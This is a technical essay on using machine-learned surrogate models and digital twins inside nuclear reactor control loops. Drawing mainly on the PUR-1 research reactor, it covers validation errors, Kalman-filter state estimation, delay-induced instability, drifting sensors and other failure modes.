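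Held-out runs show how well a surrogate copies its parent code, but the code may not match the reactor. To check the code against the reactor, the PUR-1 team placed more than 60 gold foils around the edge of the core. Neutrons make gold radioactive, so the gamma rays each foil emits afterwards show how much flux it received. The table gives the average differences the team found in this and other comparisons.

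| Comparison at PUR-1 | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Neutron code and gold foils | 6.75% |
| Flux surrogate and neutron code, whole core | 3.62% |
| Flux surrogate and gold foils | 17.81% |
| Point-kinetics model and recorded power, checked afterwards | 6.89% |
| Whole twin and measured power, during operation | 9.2% |

Even if the code's error and the surrogate's add up rather than partly cancel, the total should be only around 10%. The measured error is 17.81%, probably because the surrogate's 3.62% is an average over the whole core, while the foils were at its edge, where the surrogate does worse. For the figures to be consistent, the surrogate must differ from the code by at least 11% on average at the foil positions.

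Part of that gap may come from how the team made the comparison rather than from the network. To check the code itself, the team modelled the foils and their holders in detail and calculated the flux in a small volume around each foil. For the surrogate, they read the flux from the general grid. Whatever the cause, quoting only the 3.62% would understate the error at these positions by a factor of about five.

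Errors also pass from one model to the next and accumulate while the twin is running. The heat-and-flow model supplies temperatures to the neutron surrogates, and the point-kinetics model uses temperatures and rod positions to calculate power. The team attributes the 9.2% error in power mainly to this accumulation and to inaccurate rod-worth curves, which give each rod's effect on reactivity at each height. The result just meets the team's own target of 90% accuracy. A mistake in reactivity is especially troublesome because the resulting error in power grows every second until a measurement corrects it.

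### Correcting the model with live data

Live data need cleaning before a model can use them. PUR-1's records contain noise, missing values and sudden false readings, and some learned models fail when a value is missing. The twin's software filters the signals, fills short gaps and converts each reading to the format the next model needs. The filtering must not hide real changes in the reactor.

The twin then combines the cleaned measurements with its own prediction, a step called state estimation. PUR-1 uses a Kalman filter, a standard method that gives more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. It tracks seven quantities: the neutron population, which is the only one the detectors register, and the six stocks of fragments that will release delayed neutrons.

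In each cycle, the filter first predicts the new state from the old one:

$$\hat{x}^{-} = A\,\hat{x} \qquad\qquad P^{-} = A P A^{T} + Q$$

Here x̂ is the estimated state and P describes its uncertainty. The matrix A contains the point-kinetics equations for one time step, and Q adds uncertainty because those equations are imperfect. The filter then corrects the prediction with the measurement y:

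$$K = P^{-}H^{T}\left(H P^{-} H^{T} + R\right)^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}^{-} + K\left(y - H\hat{x}^{-}\right) \qquad\qquad P_{\text{new}} = (I - KH)\,P^{-}$$

H picks out the part of the state that the detector measures, R is the detector's noise, and I is the identity matrix. The difference y − Hx̂⁻ is called the innovation. The gain K determines how much of the innovation the filter adds to its estimate.

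Suppose the model predicts 1,000 watts with a standard deviation of 30 watts, and a detector with a standard deviation of 40 watts reads 1,050. For a single quantity, the gain is 30²/(30² + 40²), or 0.36. The filter raises its estimate by 36% of the 50-watt difference, to 1,018 watts, and the standard deviation falls from 30 watts to 24. The filter also adjusts its estimates of the six fragment stocks, because P records how errors in them correlate with errors in the neutron population, so the twin can estimate quantities that no sensor measures.

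If a measurement goes missing, the filter keeps the prediction and skips the correction. The estimate can then stand in for the detector for a while, but its uncertainty grows with each missed reading.

The innovation also provides a check on the whole arrangement. When the model and the detector are both working as assumed, innovations should be scattered around zero with a known variance S = HP⁻Hᵀ + R. The twin calculates

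$$g = \frac{(y - H\hat{x}^{-})^2}{S}$$

and raises an alarm when g is too large. With one signal and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 3.84, to which the PUR-1 team can add an extra margin. In the example, S is 30² + 40², or 2,500, so the 50-watt difference gives g = 1 and no alarm. The reading would have to differ from the prediction by more than 98 watts to set one off.

A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a test that runs every second, since it would produce about three false alarms a minute on a healthy reactor. The PUR-1 software can therefore count alarms over time to distinguish a brief burst during a planned power change from a lasting disagreement between the detector and the model. The operator cannot determine from an alarm alone which of the two is at fault.

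This correction applies to only part of the PUR-1 twin. The filter corrects the point-kinetics model, but the flux surrogate calculates its map from rod positions. A better estimate of total power therefore would not fix a 70% error in the map beside a control rod.

### A simulated twin of a salt-cooled reactor

Correcting the state isn't enough when the model has the wrong coefficients. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) examines this problem for a design for a 280-megawatt reactor cooled by molten fluoride salt. No such plant was available, so the study used a physics code from Argonne National Laboratory in its place, and every result comes from simulation.

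The surrogate in this twin combines physics equations for the pumps and for xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, with a statistical model that predicts the next state from a weighted sum of recent ones. It tracks 42 quantities and has more than 500 adjustable coefficients, but it is not a deep neural network.

The researchers corrected it with an ensemble Kalman filter, which replaces the matrix P with a set of slightly different copies of the model's state, 20 or 25 in most tests. The filter runs every copy forward, adds random noise, and measures how errors in each quantity vary with errors in the predicted measurement. From this it calculates a gain and shifts every copy toward the real reading. The method works with complicated models because it only has to run them and doesn't need their internal equations. With too few copies, however, it can underestimate the uncertainty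 in its estimates.

In the first test, the surrogate predicted too much power, and the filter corrected only the state. Each measurement brought the estimate back to the right value, but the estimate then drifted upward again because the surrogate was unchanged, so it oscillated. The researchers next let the filter also adjust the eight surrogate coefficients that most affected predicted power. This made the estimate more accurate and less uncertain. The researchers assumed almost noise-free power readings, though, so the filter might adjust the coefficients less reliably with real detectors.

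Once a month, a supervisor uses this twin to plan the reactor's hourly power and decide when to shut down for pump maintenance. The researchers trained the supervisor by reinforcement learning, which needs far more trials than the surrogate could run quickly. So they fitted a simpler neural network to the surrogate's results, and this network can simulate 60 months of operation in about one second. Because the network approximates the surrogate, which itself approximates the physics code, this extra step can add errors to the simulations used to train the supervisor.

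A separate program, the reference governor, checks each power target before it goes to the plant. It uses the surrogate to predict whether the target would break any of three limits, two on pump flow and one on the temperature of the salt leaving a heat exchanger. If so, it changes the target. Ordinary PID controllers then move the rods and adjust the pumps.

Over a simulated year, the surrogate's average error in power was below 1%, but its errors were larger while power was changing. In one demonstration, such an error made the predicted temperature slightly too low, so the governor approved a target that took the simulated plant over its limit. The researchers conclude that a surrogate they had judged by average performance is unreliable close to the limits, where its accuracy matters most. They suggest adding a safety margin to each limit.

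The twin generally followed power changes better when it received a reading about every four minutes instead of every hour, although one correction made an oscillation worse. The extra readings raised the computing time for a 3.5-hour simulation only from 45 seconds to 47.

In the last test, the temperature of the salt returning from the steam generator suddenly changed. At first, the twin used only measurements of reactor power, which didn't reveal the problem because the plant's controllers kept power on target. The surrogate had also never been trained on such an event. The researchers added a measurement of pump flow and built a new surrogate from simulations that included similar temperature changes. The twin then tracked the event, but the plant still exceeded its temperature limit, first when the change occurred and later because the surrogate again predicted too low a temperature.

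This test is good evidence that a twin can adapt to a disturbance its designers anticipated. It is much weaker evidence that a twin can adapt to an unexpected one, because the researchers chose the extra sensor and the new training data after deciding what would go wrong.

### Delivering the result in time

The last step turns an estimate into an action. *First-of-a-Kind Risk-Informed Digital Twin for Operational Decision Making*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and its partners, describes a twin that calculates how likely each available action is to keep the plant away from a trip, then checks the candidates with a separate simulation. An algorithm selects one and either sends a control signal to the equipment or informs an operator. At PUR-1, the twin passes its estimated and predicted states to the auxiliary rod's controllers, which calculate the rod movement needed to reach a chosen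 power.

A model that chooses actions needs a different test from one that predicts a measurement. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* points out that several rod movements can produce the same change in power, so scoring a controller by how closely it matches one reference movement penalizes it for choosing another that works equally well. The researchers therefore ran each proposed movement in a simulator and counted how often power ended within 1% of the target. Their controller succeeded in 6% of runs after training on 1,000 examples and in 92% after 100,000. A surrogate can be judged similarly, by whether the actions chosen with its help succeed.

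The answer also has to arrive before the next cycle begins. At PUR-1 the cycle is 1,000 milliseconds. In tests with up to 2,000 signals, encrypting the data, sending them to the twin and decrypting them took about 390 milliseconds on average. That leaves

$$1{,}000 - 390 = 610 \text{ milliseconds}$$

for the twin to calculate its results and show them to the operator. When one model needs another's output, their running times add up, so the longest such chain determines whether the twin finishes in time.

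Theos and colleagues found that the power and k calculations always finished within the 610-millisecond limit. The flux map sometimes took longer because the three-dimensional picture was slow to draw. The network itself finished well within the limit, so other parts of the twin could use its result on time while the display updated less often.

The heat-and-flow model has no surrogate and runs on a slower schedule. In the team's example, a run takes about 100 seconds and also forecasts the 100 seconds that follow, so the operator gets a useful prediction even though the starting data are old. If someone moves a rod in the meantime, the twin has to start a new run. The paper gives 8.6 hours as the typical run time for this code and doesn't explain how the example reduces it to 100 seconds.

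The 610-millisecond budget accounts for sending data from the reactor to the twin but not for sending commands back. When the twin sends a command to the auxiliary rod, the transmission uses up part of the same cycle. If it also took 390 milliseconds, only 220 would remain for the calculation. It is probably faster, since a rod command contains much less data than 2,000 signals. But 390 milliseconds is an average, and some messages will take longer, so a twin that only just fits into the remaining time would miss some cycles. Late commands can make the reactor harder to control.

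## What changes when the model enters the control loop

Good results in offline tests show that a surrogate's answers are close to the reference under the conditions of the test. The argument that a model inside a control loop needs more than such tests rests on six premises:

1. Nobody reviews an output before it takes effect.
2. Each output changes the plant, and so changes the model's next inputs.
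3. Errors matter at the states the plant actually reaches, so good average accuracy on test data is not enough.
4. The plant ages and its owner modifies it, and the model has to keep up.
5. A correct answer that arrives late is a wrong answer.
6. An analyst can choose pessimistic assumptions, but a controller's error can do harm in either direction.

If these premises are true, validating the model is not enough to assure the control loop, which also includes the controller, the communication links and the plant. There is a serious objection to each premise, and some premises need qualifying.

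### Acting without review

A twin that sends PUR-1 a command every second sends 86,400 a day, far too many for anyone to check.

Offline codes also affect how a plant runs, through the limits they set. A trip setting from a faulty calculation can leave a plant badly protected for years, while a bad command from a model in the control loop may last only until the next cycle. But a licence contains relatively few such limits, and the owner and the regulator have months to check them.

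As with an ordinary PID controller, nobody reviews the commands of a machine-learning model in the control loop. Engineers accept this in a PID controller because it has only three main coefficients, so they can work out in advance how it will respond to almost any error. A neural network can have millions of weights, and testers mostly have to sample its behaviour. The lack of review matters more when the software is harder to analyse.

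A slower program can do some of the checking. Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues tried this in *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) on a simulated pressurised-water reactor, where 24 hours of rod movements must be replanned when the grid's request changes at the last minute. A learned surrogate, 100 to 500 times faster than the full plant model, produces a draft plan, which an optimiser then refines using the full model.

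With a good surrogate, the plan after five rounds of refinement typically scored 85% better than one the optimiser had started from scratch. Two weaker neural networks misled the optimiser, and their plans scored about 70% worse. Because the full model always does the final refinement, a bad draft should only take longer to refine, but there may not be enough time. After five rounds, 5% of the plans still broke a limit on the power imbalance between the core's upper and lower halves, and after ten rounds none did. Each round takes about a minute, which is fast enough for a 24-hour plan but too slow for a one-second control cycle.

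### A model that changes its own inputs

In a control loop, an error in one run of a surrogate model affects the next run, which doesn't happen in an offline study. If the surrogate overestimates power, the controller pushes a rod in, real power falls, and the surrogate's next inputs come from a reactor that its own error has changed. A series of such errors can take the plant to conditions that were rare in the training data. *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (2022) calls this distribution mismatch and reduces it by adding to the training data states that the learned controller reaches.

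According to the same paper, a feedback controller, which keeps responding to the plant's state, copes better with disturbances and model errors than one that follows a fixed plan. Some feedback controllers, including PID controllers, act on accumulated error. Lecture slides from Lund University give a short proof that if such a loop settles, the remaining error must be zero, because any other error would keep accumulating and changing the command. Such a controller can therefore bring power exactly to its target even when its model of the rods is 10% wrong.

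This reply covers many small, steady errors, but only under two conditions. The loop must be stable, and feedback can itself cause instability, according to the Lund slides. The controller also needs a measurement of the quantity it is trying to correct. If its only reading of fuel temperature is a surrogate's estimate that is 20 °C too low, feedback will bring the estimate to the target, but the fuel will settle 20 °C above the target and the controller will detect no error.

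### Accuracy at the states the plant reaches

The French group that tested the planning surrogate has also shown that an average can reveal little about control. In *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained neural networks to imitate a model predictive controller on a simulated pressurised-water reactor. The original controller predicts the reactor's behaviour over the next 30 minutes and calculates how much boron solution or pure water to add to the coolant. Boron absorbs neutrons, so these additions slowly change reactivity throughout the core. While the plant follows demand, the controller must keep the power balance between the top and bottom of the core within 5 percentage points of a reference.

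The researchers tested the networks on 500 runs of 48 hours, all chosen because the original controller could complete them within the limit.

| Test of the imitating networks | Result |
|---|---|
| Average difference from the original controller's commands | 0.7% to 1.0% |
| Runs within the limit, familiar patterns of demand | 94% to 97% |
| Runs within the limit, unfamiliar patterns of demand | 10% to 26% |
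| Unfamiliar patterns, with a safety check added | 98.5% to 98.7% |

The unfamiliar patterns came from another 175 runs in which the grid could reverse a planned power change at short notice. Doubling the size of one network brought its commands closer to the original's but did not reduce the share of runs that broke the limit.

The safety check simulated each proposed series of commands with the full plant model and switched to the original controller if the commands would break the limit. Even under the unfamiliar patterns, it rejected only about 3% of the proposals. Replacing these prevented nearly all the failures, so an average over all the commands was a poor guide to whether a run would succeed. The check depends on an accurate plant model, and here it apparently used the same equations that simulated the plant, so it would probably work less well on a real reactor.

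Those networks imitated a controller rather than a plant, but there is similar evidence about plant models. *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022) compares two learned models. One had much larger prediction errors over 100 test runs, but a predictive controller followed its target better with that model. In tests on a quadrotor drone, controllers using the kind of model that had predicted worse succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 18% for the other kind.

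The paper's likely explanation is that a controller depends on how the predicted outcome changes when the command changes slightly, and the winning model predicted this change more accurately. In a reactor, the equivalent quantity is how much an extra centimetre of rod movement changes power. A surrogate can predict power well almost everywhere and still get this slope wrong. The rod-worth curves that account for much of the PUR-1 twin's error determine this slope.

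*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) names the general problem. Engineers fit a model to data, but they want it to produce good control, and a close fit does not guarantee that.

The drone result is also a reason not to demand extreme accuracy everywhere, since the less accurate model was the better one to use. A sensible test would focus on the states and slopes that the controller relies on. Engineers can only partly identify these in advance, because a different controller would take the same plant to different states. A surrogate that works well with one controller therefore needs new tests before an owner uses it with another.

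### A plant that changes after the tests

Fuel burns up, sensors drift, and staff rearrange the core, as they did at the Missouri research reactor.

After building a digital twin of the PUR-1 reactor, Theos and colleagues reported that offline validation alone is insufficient. Models trained on historical or simulated data become unreliable when the reactor moves outside the conditions in those data. The training data may also contain too little of the sensor noise, communication problems and everyday variation that a live model encounters. The team concluded that engineers need to reassess learned models periodically against new operating data, and recalibrate or retrain them when necessary.

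This judgement deserves weight because it comes from people who have run such a twin on a real reactor. It is not an experimental result, as the paper gives no figures for how quickly any model lost accuracy. It is good evidence that models go out of date, but weaker evidence about what happens when an outdated model is moving a control rod, because the twin acted as an adviser in its main trial.

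Offline analyses also go out of date, but a twin has the advantage of receiving new measurements every second. If those measurements are used to correct only the estimated state, however, a wrong coefficient stays wrong, as in the simulated salt-cooled reactor.

Retraining can fix the coefficient, but the retrained surrogate is no longer the model the engineers tested. The owner must then repeat at least some of the tests or show that the change stays within agreed bounds. *Project Summary of Digital Twin Regulatory Viability in Nuclear Energy Applications* (Yadav, Eskins and colleagues, 2022), which summarises research for the NRC, includes change management and licence amendments among the regulated activities for which twins merit special consideration.

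### How delay turns a tolerable error into an unstable loop

A small example shows how a late answer and a wrong one can combine. Suppose a controller moves a rod once per cycle, and each cycle is long enough for power to settle at a new level afterwards. Let x(k) be the difference between power and its target at cycle k, let u(k) be the rod movement, and let b be the change in power per unit of movement:

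$$x(k+1) = x(k) + b\,u(k)$$

The controller has only the surrogate's estimate of b, written b̂. It chooses the movement that should cancel the whole deviation at once, u(k) = −x(k)/b̂. With g = b/b̂, the equation becomes

$$x(k+1) = (1-g)\,x(k)$$

If the estimate is exact, g is 1 and the deviation disappears after one cycle. For any g between 0 and 2, the deviation shrinks each cycle because it is multiplied by 1 − g, which lies between −1 and 1. The loop would therefore still settle if the surrogate underestimated the rod's effect by almost half.

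Now suppose the controller acts on a reading that is one cycle old:

$$x(k+1) = x(k) - g\,x(k-1)$$

Substituting x(k) = zᵏ gives z² − z + g = 0. When g is greater than 1/4, both values of z are complex numbers of size √g, so the deviation oscillates and its amplitude is multiplied by √g each control cycle. The oscillations die away only if g is below 1.

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, quotes the general rule from earlier work. With d cycles of delay, the loop is stable if and only if

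$$0 < g < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}$$

The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with one cycle and 0.618 with two.

Take a surrogate that underestimates the rod's effect by 30%. Then b̂ is 0.7b and g is about 1.43. If a disturbance puts power 100 kilowatts above its target, the deviations in kilowatts are as follows:

| Cycle | 30% underestimate, no delay | Exact estimate, one cycle of delay | 30% underestimate, one cycle of delay |
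|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −43 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 18 | 0 | −43 |
| 3 | −8 | −100 | −186 |
| 4 | 3 | −100 | −124 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | 141 |
| 6 | 1 | 100 | 319 |

With the same surrogate, the control loop settles if there is no delay but diverges if there is a delay of one cycle, with swings that double in size about every four cycles. The surrogate would get the same score on an offline test in both cases.

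The middle column shows that an exact model would not solve the problem. When the controller corrects for the whole deviation using an old reading, the swings never die away, because it repeats a correction it has already made. Controllers therefore have to allow for delay, for example by making only half the calculated correction. This lowers the effective g of the faulty surrogate to 0.71, so the loop settles with one cycle of delay but would still diverge with two.

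The controller can also correct for the delay by adding the predicted effect of its last command to the old reading before calculating the next command. If the delay is exactly one cycle, this brings the upper limit on g back to 2. But if the reading is two cycles old and the controller allows for only one, this loop diverges even with an exact surrogate. Delays on a real network vary, and the PUR-1 twin models the reactor's communications so that every message can have a different delay. Time stamps on the readings would let a controller work out how old each one is.

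How much a delay matters depends on how quickly the controller tries to correct a deviation. Many reactor decisions are slow, and half a second of delay hardly matters when a controller adjusts boron over ten minutes. Few designers would have a controller correct the whole deviation in a single step. But an owner who installs a twin to follow demand more closely has a reason to choose faster corrections, which leave less room for delay.

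The equation also suits a power reactor better than it suits PUR-1, because temperature feedback in a power reactor makes power settle after a small rod movement. At PUR-1, power keeps rising or falling until something cancels the added reactivity, so a late correction must reverse a larger change in power.

### Errors that can do harm in either direction

PUR-1's safety analysts deliberately assumed that the instruments could badly understate power. If the instruments were more accurate than that, the reactor was safer than the analysts had calculated. Analysts can make such pessimistic assumptions because they only need to determine whether the fuel stays below its limit.

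No value of b̂, the controller's assumed rod strength, is safe in every situation. If b̂ is too low, the controller moves the rods too far and power may oscillate. If b̂ is too high, the controller moves them too little. For example, with b̂ at twice the true value and no delay, each cycle removes only half of the remaining deviation. Power then takes longer to return to its target after a disturbance, and a growing disturbance may reach a trip setting before the controller corrects it.

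Designers can protect against oscillation by deliberately assuming that the rods are stronger than they are. In the example, a loop with two cycles of delay needs b̂ to be at least 62% above the true value. Overestimating rod strength slows the response, so the designer has to decide how slow a response the plant can tolerate and then check both ends of the range.

The premise is weaker where a controller has a one-sided limit. In the simulated salt-cooled reactor, a safety margin on the temperature limit would work much like a pessimistic assumption in offline analysis, but would reduce performance somewhat.

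### A validated model in an untested loop

Control engineers have a standard demonstration that offline similarity is a poor guide to behaviour in a loop. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* borrows it from a textbook by Åström and Murray, and the *Control Theory Tutorial* plots the results. It compares three simple systems, written here in the usual notation of control theory:

$$P_1 = \frac{100}{s+1} \qquad P_2 = \frac{100}{(s+1)(0.025s+1)^2} \qquad P_3 = \frac{100}{s-1}$$

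When P₁ receives a sudden constant input, its output rises smoothly and gets most of the way to its final value within a few seconds. P₂ does the same with two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. The two responses never differ by more than 5% of the final value, so P₁ would pass many offline tests as a model of P₂. P₃ is unstable, and its output grows without bound on its own, so nobody would accept P₁ as a model of it.

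In a feedback loop, each system's input is the gap between the target and its output. P₁ settles within a tenth of a second at 99% of the target. P₂, which nearly matched P₁ in the offline comparison, oscillates more and more widely because its small lags matter greatly when the loop corrects so fast. P₃, which looked different from P₁ offline, settles almost exactly as P₁ does, at 101% of the target.

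The best argument against asking too much of a surrogate is that ordinary controllers already rely on imperfect models, and many work well. *Design of a Supervisory Control System for Autonomous Operation of Advanced Reactors* (2022), from Argonne National Laboratory, gives an example. It describes a controller for a 320-megawatt salt-cooled reactor design, based on a model fitted to data. A filter estimates the quantities that no sensor measures, and another part of the system keeps the simulated plant within its limits during routine power changes.

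Models of a plant are almost never perfect, but engineers can still use them to design a stable control loop, according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. They define a set of possible plants around the model and design the controller to keep the loop stable for every plant in the set. This works only if the set is wide enough to include the real plant, so engineers need a bound on the model's error.

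A designer needs to know a surrogate's validity domain, the range of plant conditions over which its error has been shown to stay within a stated bound. An average error does not provide this bound. PUR-1's flux surrogate, for instance, is far less accurate near the control rods than on average. For control, the bound also has to cover the predicted effect of each command, and the designer has to include the delay in the analysis.

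Validating the model alone is not enough. Ordinary controllers also use imperfect models, but their designers analyse the control loop as well. A learned surrogate can be part of a sound loop if its designers do the same analysis, although its error is usually harder to bound. Yadav, Eskins and colleagues list the verification and validation of integrated models as a key challenge for nuclear twins, separate from building models that run in real time.

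*Regulatory Considerations of Digital Twins for Nuclear Applications* (Yadav, Wells and colleagues, 2023) reports that most current and planned nuclear twins are for systems without a safety function. A badly behaved loop in one of those systems would usually do limited harm, causing poor operation and more demands on the protection system.

The table compares what a reviewer would need to ask about an offline simulator and about a component in the control loop.

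| Subject | Offline simulator | Component in the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Has a qualified person checked this result and its assumptions? | What limits the harm from a wrong output that nobody has checked? |
| Inputs | Did the analyst choose the right cases? | Where could the model's own errors take the plant? |
| Accuracy | Is the error small compared with the margin to the limit? | Is there a bound on the error at the states the plant will reach, including the effect of each command? |
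| Changes to the plant | Does the analysis still describe the plant? | How will staff notice that the model is out of date, and who tests the retrained version? |
| Time | Will the result be ready before the decision? | Is the loop stable with the longest likely delay, and what happens if a command is later still? |
| Direction of error | Are the assumptions pessimistic enough? | Does the loop work acceptably if the model errs either way? |
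| What to test | The code, its inputs and the analyst's method | The model, controller, communication links and equipment working together |

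## How a twin in the loop fails, and whether it can tell

Engineers can bound a surrogate's error only for conditions they have tested. A reactor can leave those conditions, and a control loop can also fail within them because of a bad sensor, a lost message or a controller fault. The twin's output often still looks normal, so staff need other signs of trouble.

| Failure | What staff may notice | What may detect it |
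|---|---|---|
| Conditions outside the training data | Often nothing, since the output stays smooth and plausible | Checks on the inputs, or an uncertainty estimate that grows |
| A transient missing from the training data | Predictions that trail or overshoot the readings | The Kalman filter's disagreement test, if a sensor measures something the transient affects |
| A drifting sensor | The model and the sensor agree, while other instruments slowly diverge | Comparison with a different kind of sensor |
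| Late, missing or stale data | Gaps, or a reading that stops changing | Time stamps and message counters |
| A fault shared by several systems | Several models agree and all are wrong | Measurements, or a model built from different code and data |
| Deliberately altered data | Possibly nothing, or what looks like an ordinary fault | Authenticated messages and independent instruments |
| A controller that exploits model errors | Results that are regularly worse than predicted | A running comparison of predicted and actual results |

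### Unfamiliar conditions

A surrogate returns an answer for any input, including rod positions far from every training run. For such inputs, the answer depends heavily on the type of model. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, none of them nuclear. In one test, they trained models on buildings with a glazing ratio of up to 25% and applied them to buildings at 40%.

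The new buildings needed 25.4 kilowatt-hours of heating per square metre on average. A model made of decision trees predicted 22.8, the same as it predicted for 25% glazing, because trees repeat the last value from their training. A group of neural networks continued the trend and predicted 24.5. A Gaussian process moved back toward the average of its training data and predicted 21.9. All three predictions would look normal on a display.

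A surrogate that repeats its last value beyond the edge of its training data would be particularly harmful in a reactor, because it would predict that moving a control rod further has no effect while the real rod kept changing the power.

Software can detect when an input falls outside the range of the training data. A change in the plant is much harder to detect if the inputs stay within that range. At the Missouri research reactor, the same regulating-rod movement had different effects in different core arrangements, and software could not identify the arrangement from the rod's position alone.

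Lawal and colleagues' data include a similar case from a cheap air-quality sensor in an Italian city. They trained models on readings from before December 2004 and tested them on the following months. For each input, at most 1.6% of the new readings fell outside the range of the training data. But a Gaussian process's 95% intervals contained the true pollution level only 69% to 74% of the time. The error appeared in winter and stayed about the same until March, so tests on the earlier months did not reveal it.

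### Unfamiliar transients

A surrogate can also fail when every input is in range but the plant reached that state in a way the training data did not cover. After a large power reactor reduces power, xenon builds up in the fuel for several hours and absorbs neutrons. The same rod heights can then give a different k from one hour to the next, and a surrogate whose only input is rod heights cannot reproduce that change.

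PUR-1 runs at such low power that xenon matters little, but its flux surrogate was also trained only on steady-state runs. According to Theos and colleagues, the twin automatically brings in the point-kinetics model when measured power changes by more than 0.5% per second. The rule is sensible for fast transients, but a slow one could stay below the threshold.

The disagreement test helps only if the transient disturbs something that a sensor measures. In the simulated salt-cooled reactor, for example, power readings alone did not reveal the sudden temperature change. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* also reports that after the researchers replaced the surrogate, the reference governor still used a set of permitted operating conditions calculated during the original offline training. The researchers attribute the remaining limit violations to this set and to the surrogate's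 errors. When staff update one part of a twin, they have to find every other part that depended on the old version.

### A drifting sensor

State estimation can hide a sensor fault by treating it as a change in the plant. Theos and colleagues list calibration drift as one cause of irregularities in PUR-1's operating data, so the design of a live twin has to allow for such drift.

The earlier Kalman filter example shows how this happens. The filter had a gain K of 0.36 and raised an alarm when a reading differed from the prediction by more than 98 watts. Suppose the reactor runs steadily at 1,000 watts, the model predicts that power will stay where it was last estimated, and the detector starts to read too high by an extra watt every minute. That is r = 1/60 watt per one-second cycle. Once the estimate is rising at the same rate as the reading, each correction must equal r:

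$$K\nu = r \qquad\qquad \nu = \frac{r}{K} = \frac{1/60}{0.36} \approx 0.05 \text{ watts}$$

Here ν is the average gap between the reading and the prediction. After two hours the estimate is wrong by about 120 watts, or 12%, but the average gap is only a twentieth of a watt. The detector would have to drift by about 35 watts every second to set off the alarm without help from noise. Individual gaps scatter by about 50 watts from cycle to cycle, so averaging them would take about four months of continuous readings to show a bias this small clearly.

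A controller that uses this estimate will lower the real power to keep the reading on target, or raise it if the detector drifts the other way. PUR-1's rod positions would show little sign of either change, because a reactor with almost no temperature feedback is critical at nearly the same rod heights at 1,000 watts and at 1,120.

A large power reactor has more ways to detect the fault. Higher power heats the coolant more, and operators regularly check their neutron detectors against the heat the coolant carries away. A twin could make the same comparison continuously. It would need sensors that work on different principles, since two detectors of the same type may drift together.

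A filter that also adjusts the model's coefficients can cause longer-lasting errors. It may fit a false reading by changing the model, which then gives wrong results for other quantities. In the salt-cooled reactor study, noise in the filter's estimates caused the twin to predict more wear in the main pump. This shows how an estimation error can look like equipment wear, although the study did not simulate a drifting sensor. An owner misled by such an error might shut down the reactor to repair a healthy pump.

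### Missing and stale data

When messages stop arriving, the Kalman filter's prediction can replace the missing measurement in PUR-1's PID controller. How long this works depends on the model's error in reactivity. Suppose an operator moves a rod during the gap and the model overestimates the resulting reactivity by 0.0008, roughly the typical error inferred earlier for the k surrogate. Prompt neutrons respond almost at once, and the estimated power jumps by a factor of

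$$\frac{\beta}{\beta-\rho} = \frac{0.0075}{0.0075-0.0008} \approx 1.12$$

even if the real power has not changed. The 12% error then grows until the readings return.

A stale reading can do more harm than a missing one because it is harder to recognise. The software may accept the last value as new and keep correcting the twin's estimate toward it. During steady operation a stale reading looks normal, and the fault appears only when power changes and the reading does not. Real signals contain noise, so software can flag a reading that repeats exactly for many cycles. Time stamps are more reliable, provided the equipment at the sensor adds them. If a server adds them later, an old value can receive a new time.

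Theos and colleagues show both a PID controller and a predictive controller following a change in target during bursts of lost messages. They also tested the filter and its alarm under real operating scenarios and reported "high alignment with real data", but they don't report how many faults the alarm caught. The results support using the filter to bridge short gaps, but don't show how reliably it would detect stale data.

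### Faults shared with other systems

Comparing two models reveals only the errors they do not share. At PUR-1, the surrogates for k and neutron flux learned from the same high-fidelity neutron code, which also supplied the delayed-neutron data in the point-kinetics model. If that code described the fuel incorrectly, all three models could agree and still be wrong. The gold foils gave a more independent check because they measured the neutrons directly.

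The same problem affects training simulators and safety monitors that use the twin's parent code. In a fleet of identical reactors, one faulty software update could also cause the same bad command at every plant that reached the same conditions, perhaps on the same day if all of them were following the same change in demand.

Hazard analysts try to find such links before a plant runs. With a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event, such as a failed shutdown, and work backwards through the combinations of faults that could cause it. With systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the control loop and look for commands that would be unsafe in a particular situation. At PUR-1, one such command would be to move the auxiliary rod based on a power reading several seconds old.

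*A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) combines fault trees with STPA to find common-cause failures in equipment with several backup channels. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) uses the combined method in a wider risk assessment. It warns that analysts who leave safety features such as redundancy out of the control diagram may overlook faults that the redundant channels share. Both studies cover digital control equipment in general, not learned twins.

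Machine learning makes this kind of analysis harder. The survey in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that no study it covered analysed anything smaller than a whole component. For a twin, an analysis at that level could record that "the surrogate gives the wrong power" without identifying whether the cause was a gap in the training runs, an error in the parent code or a badly filtered signal. Those causes need different remedies, and an error in the parent code is the most likely to affect other systems. The paper proposes a more detailed method and tries it on an automatic braking system, among other cases.

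*Quantifying and combining uncertainty for improving the behavior of Digital Twin Systems* (2024) cites a review of uncertainty and software risk in the nuclear digital twins of the Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System, a North Carolina State University project.

### Deliberately altered data

An attacker who can alter a twin's data may be able to cause several of these failures and choose when they happen. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) reports that physically plausible changes to fewer than 1% of the inputs can cause serious errors in neural operators that model heat and flow in nuclear systems. Checking that each reading is within its normal range is therefore a weak defence.

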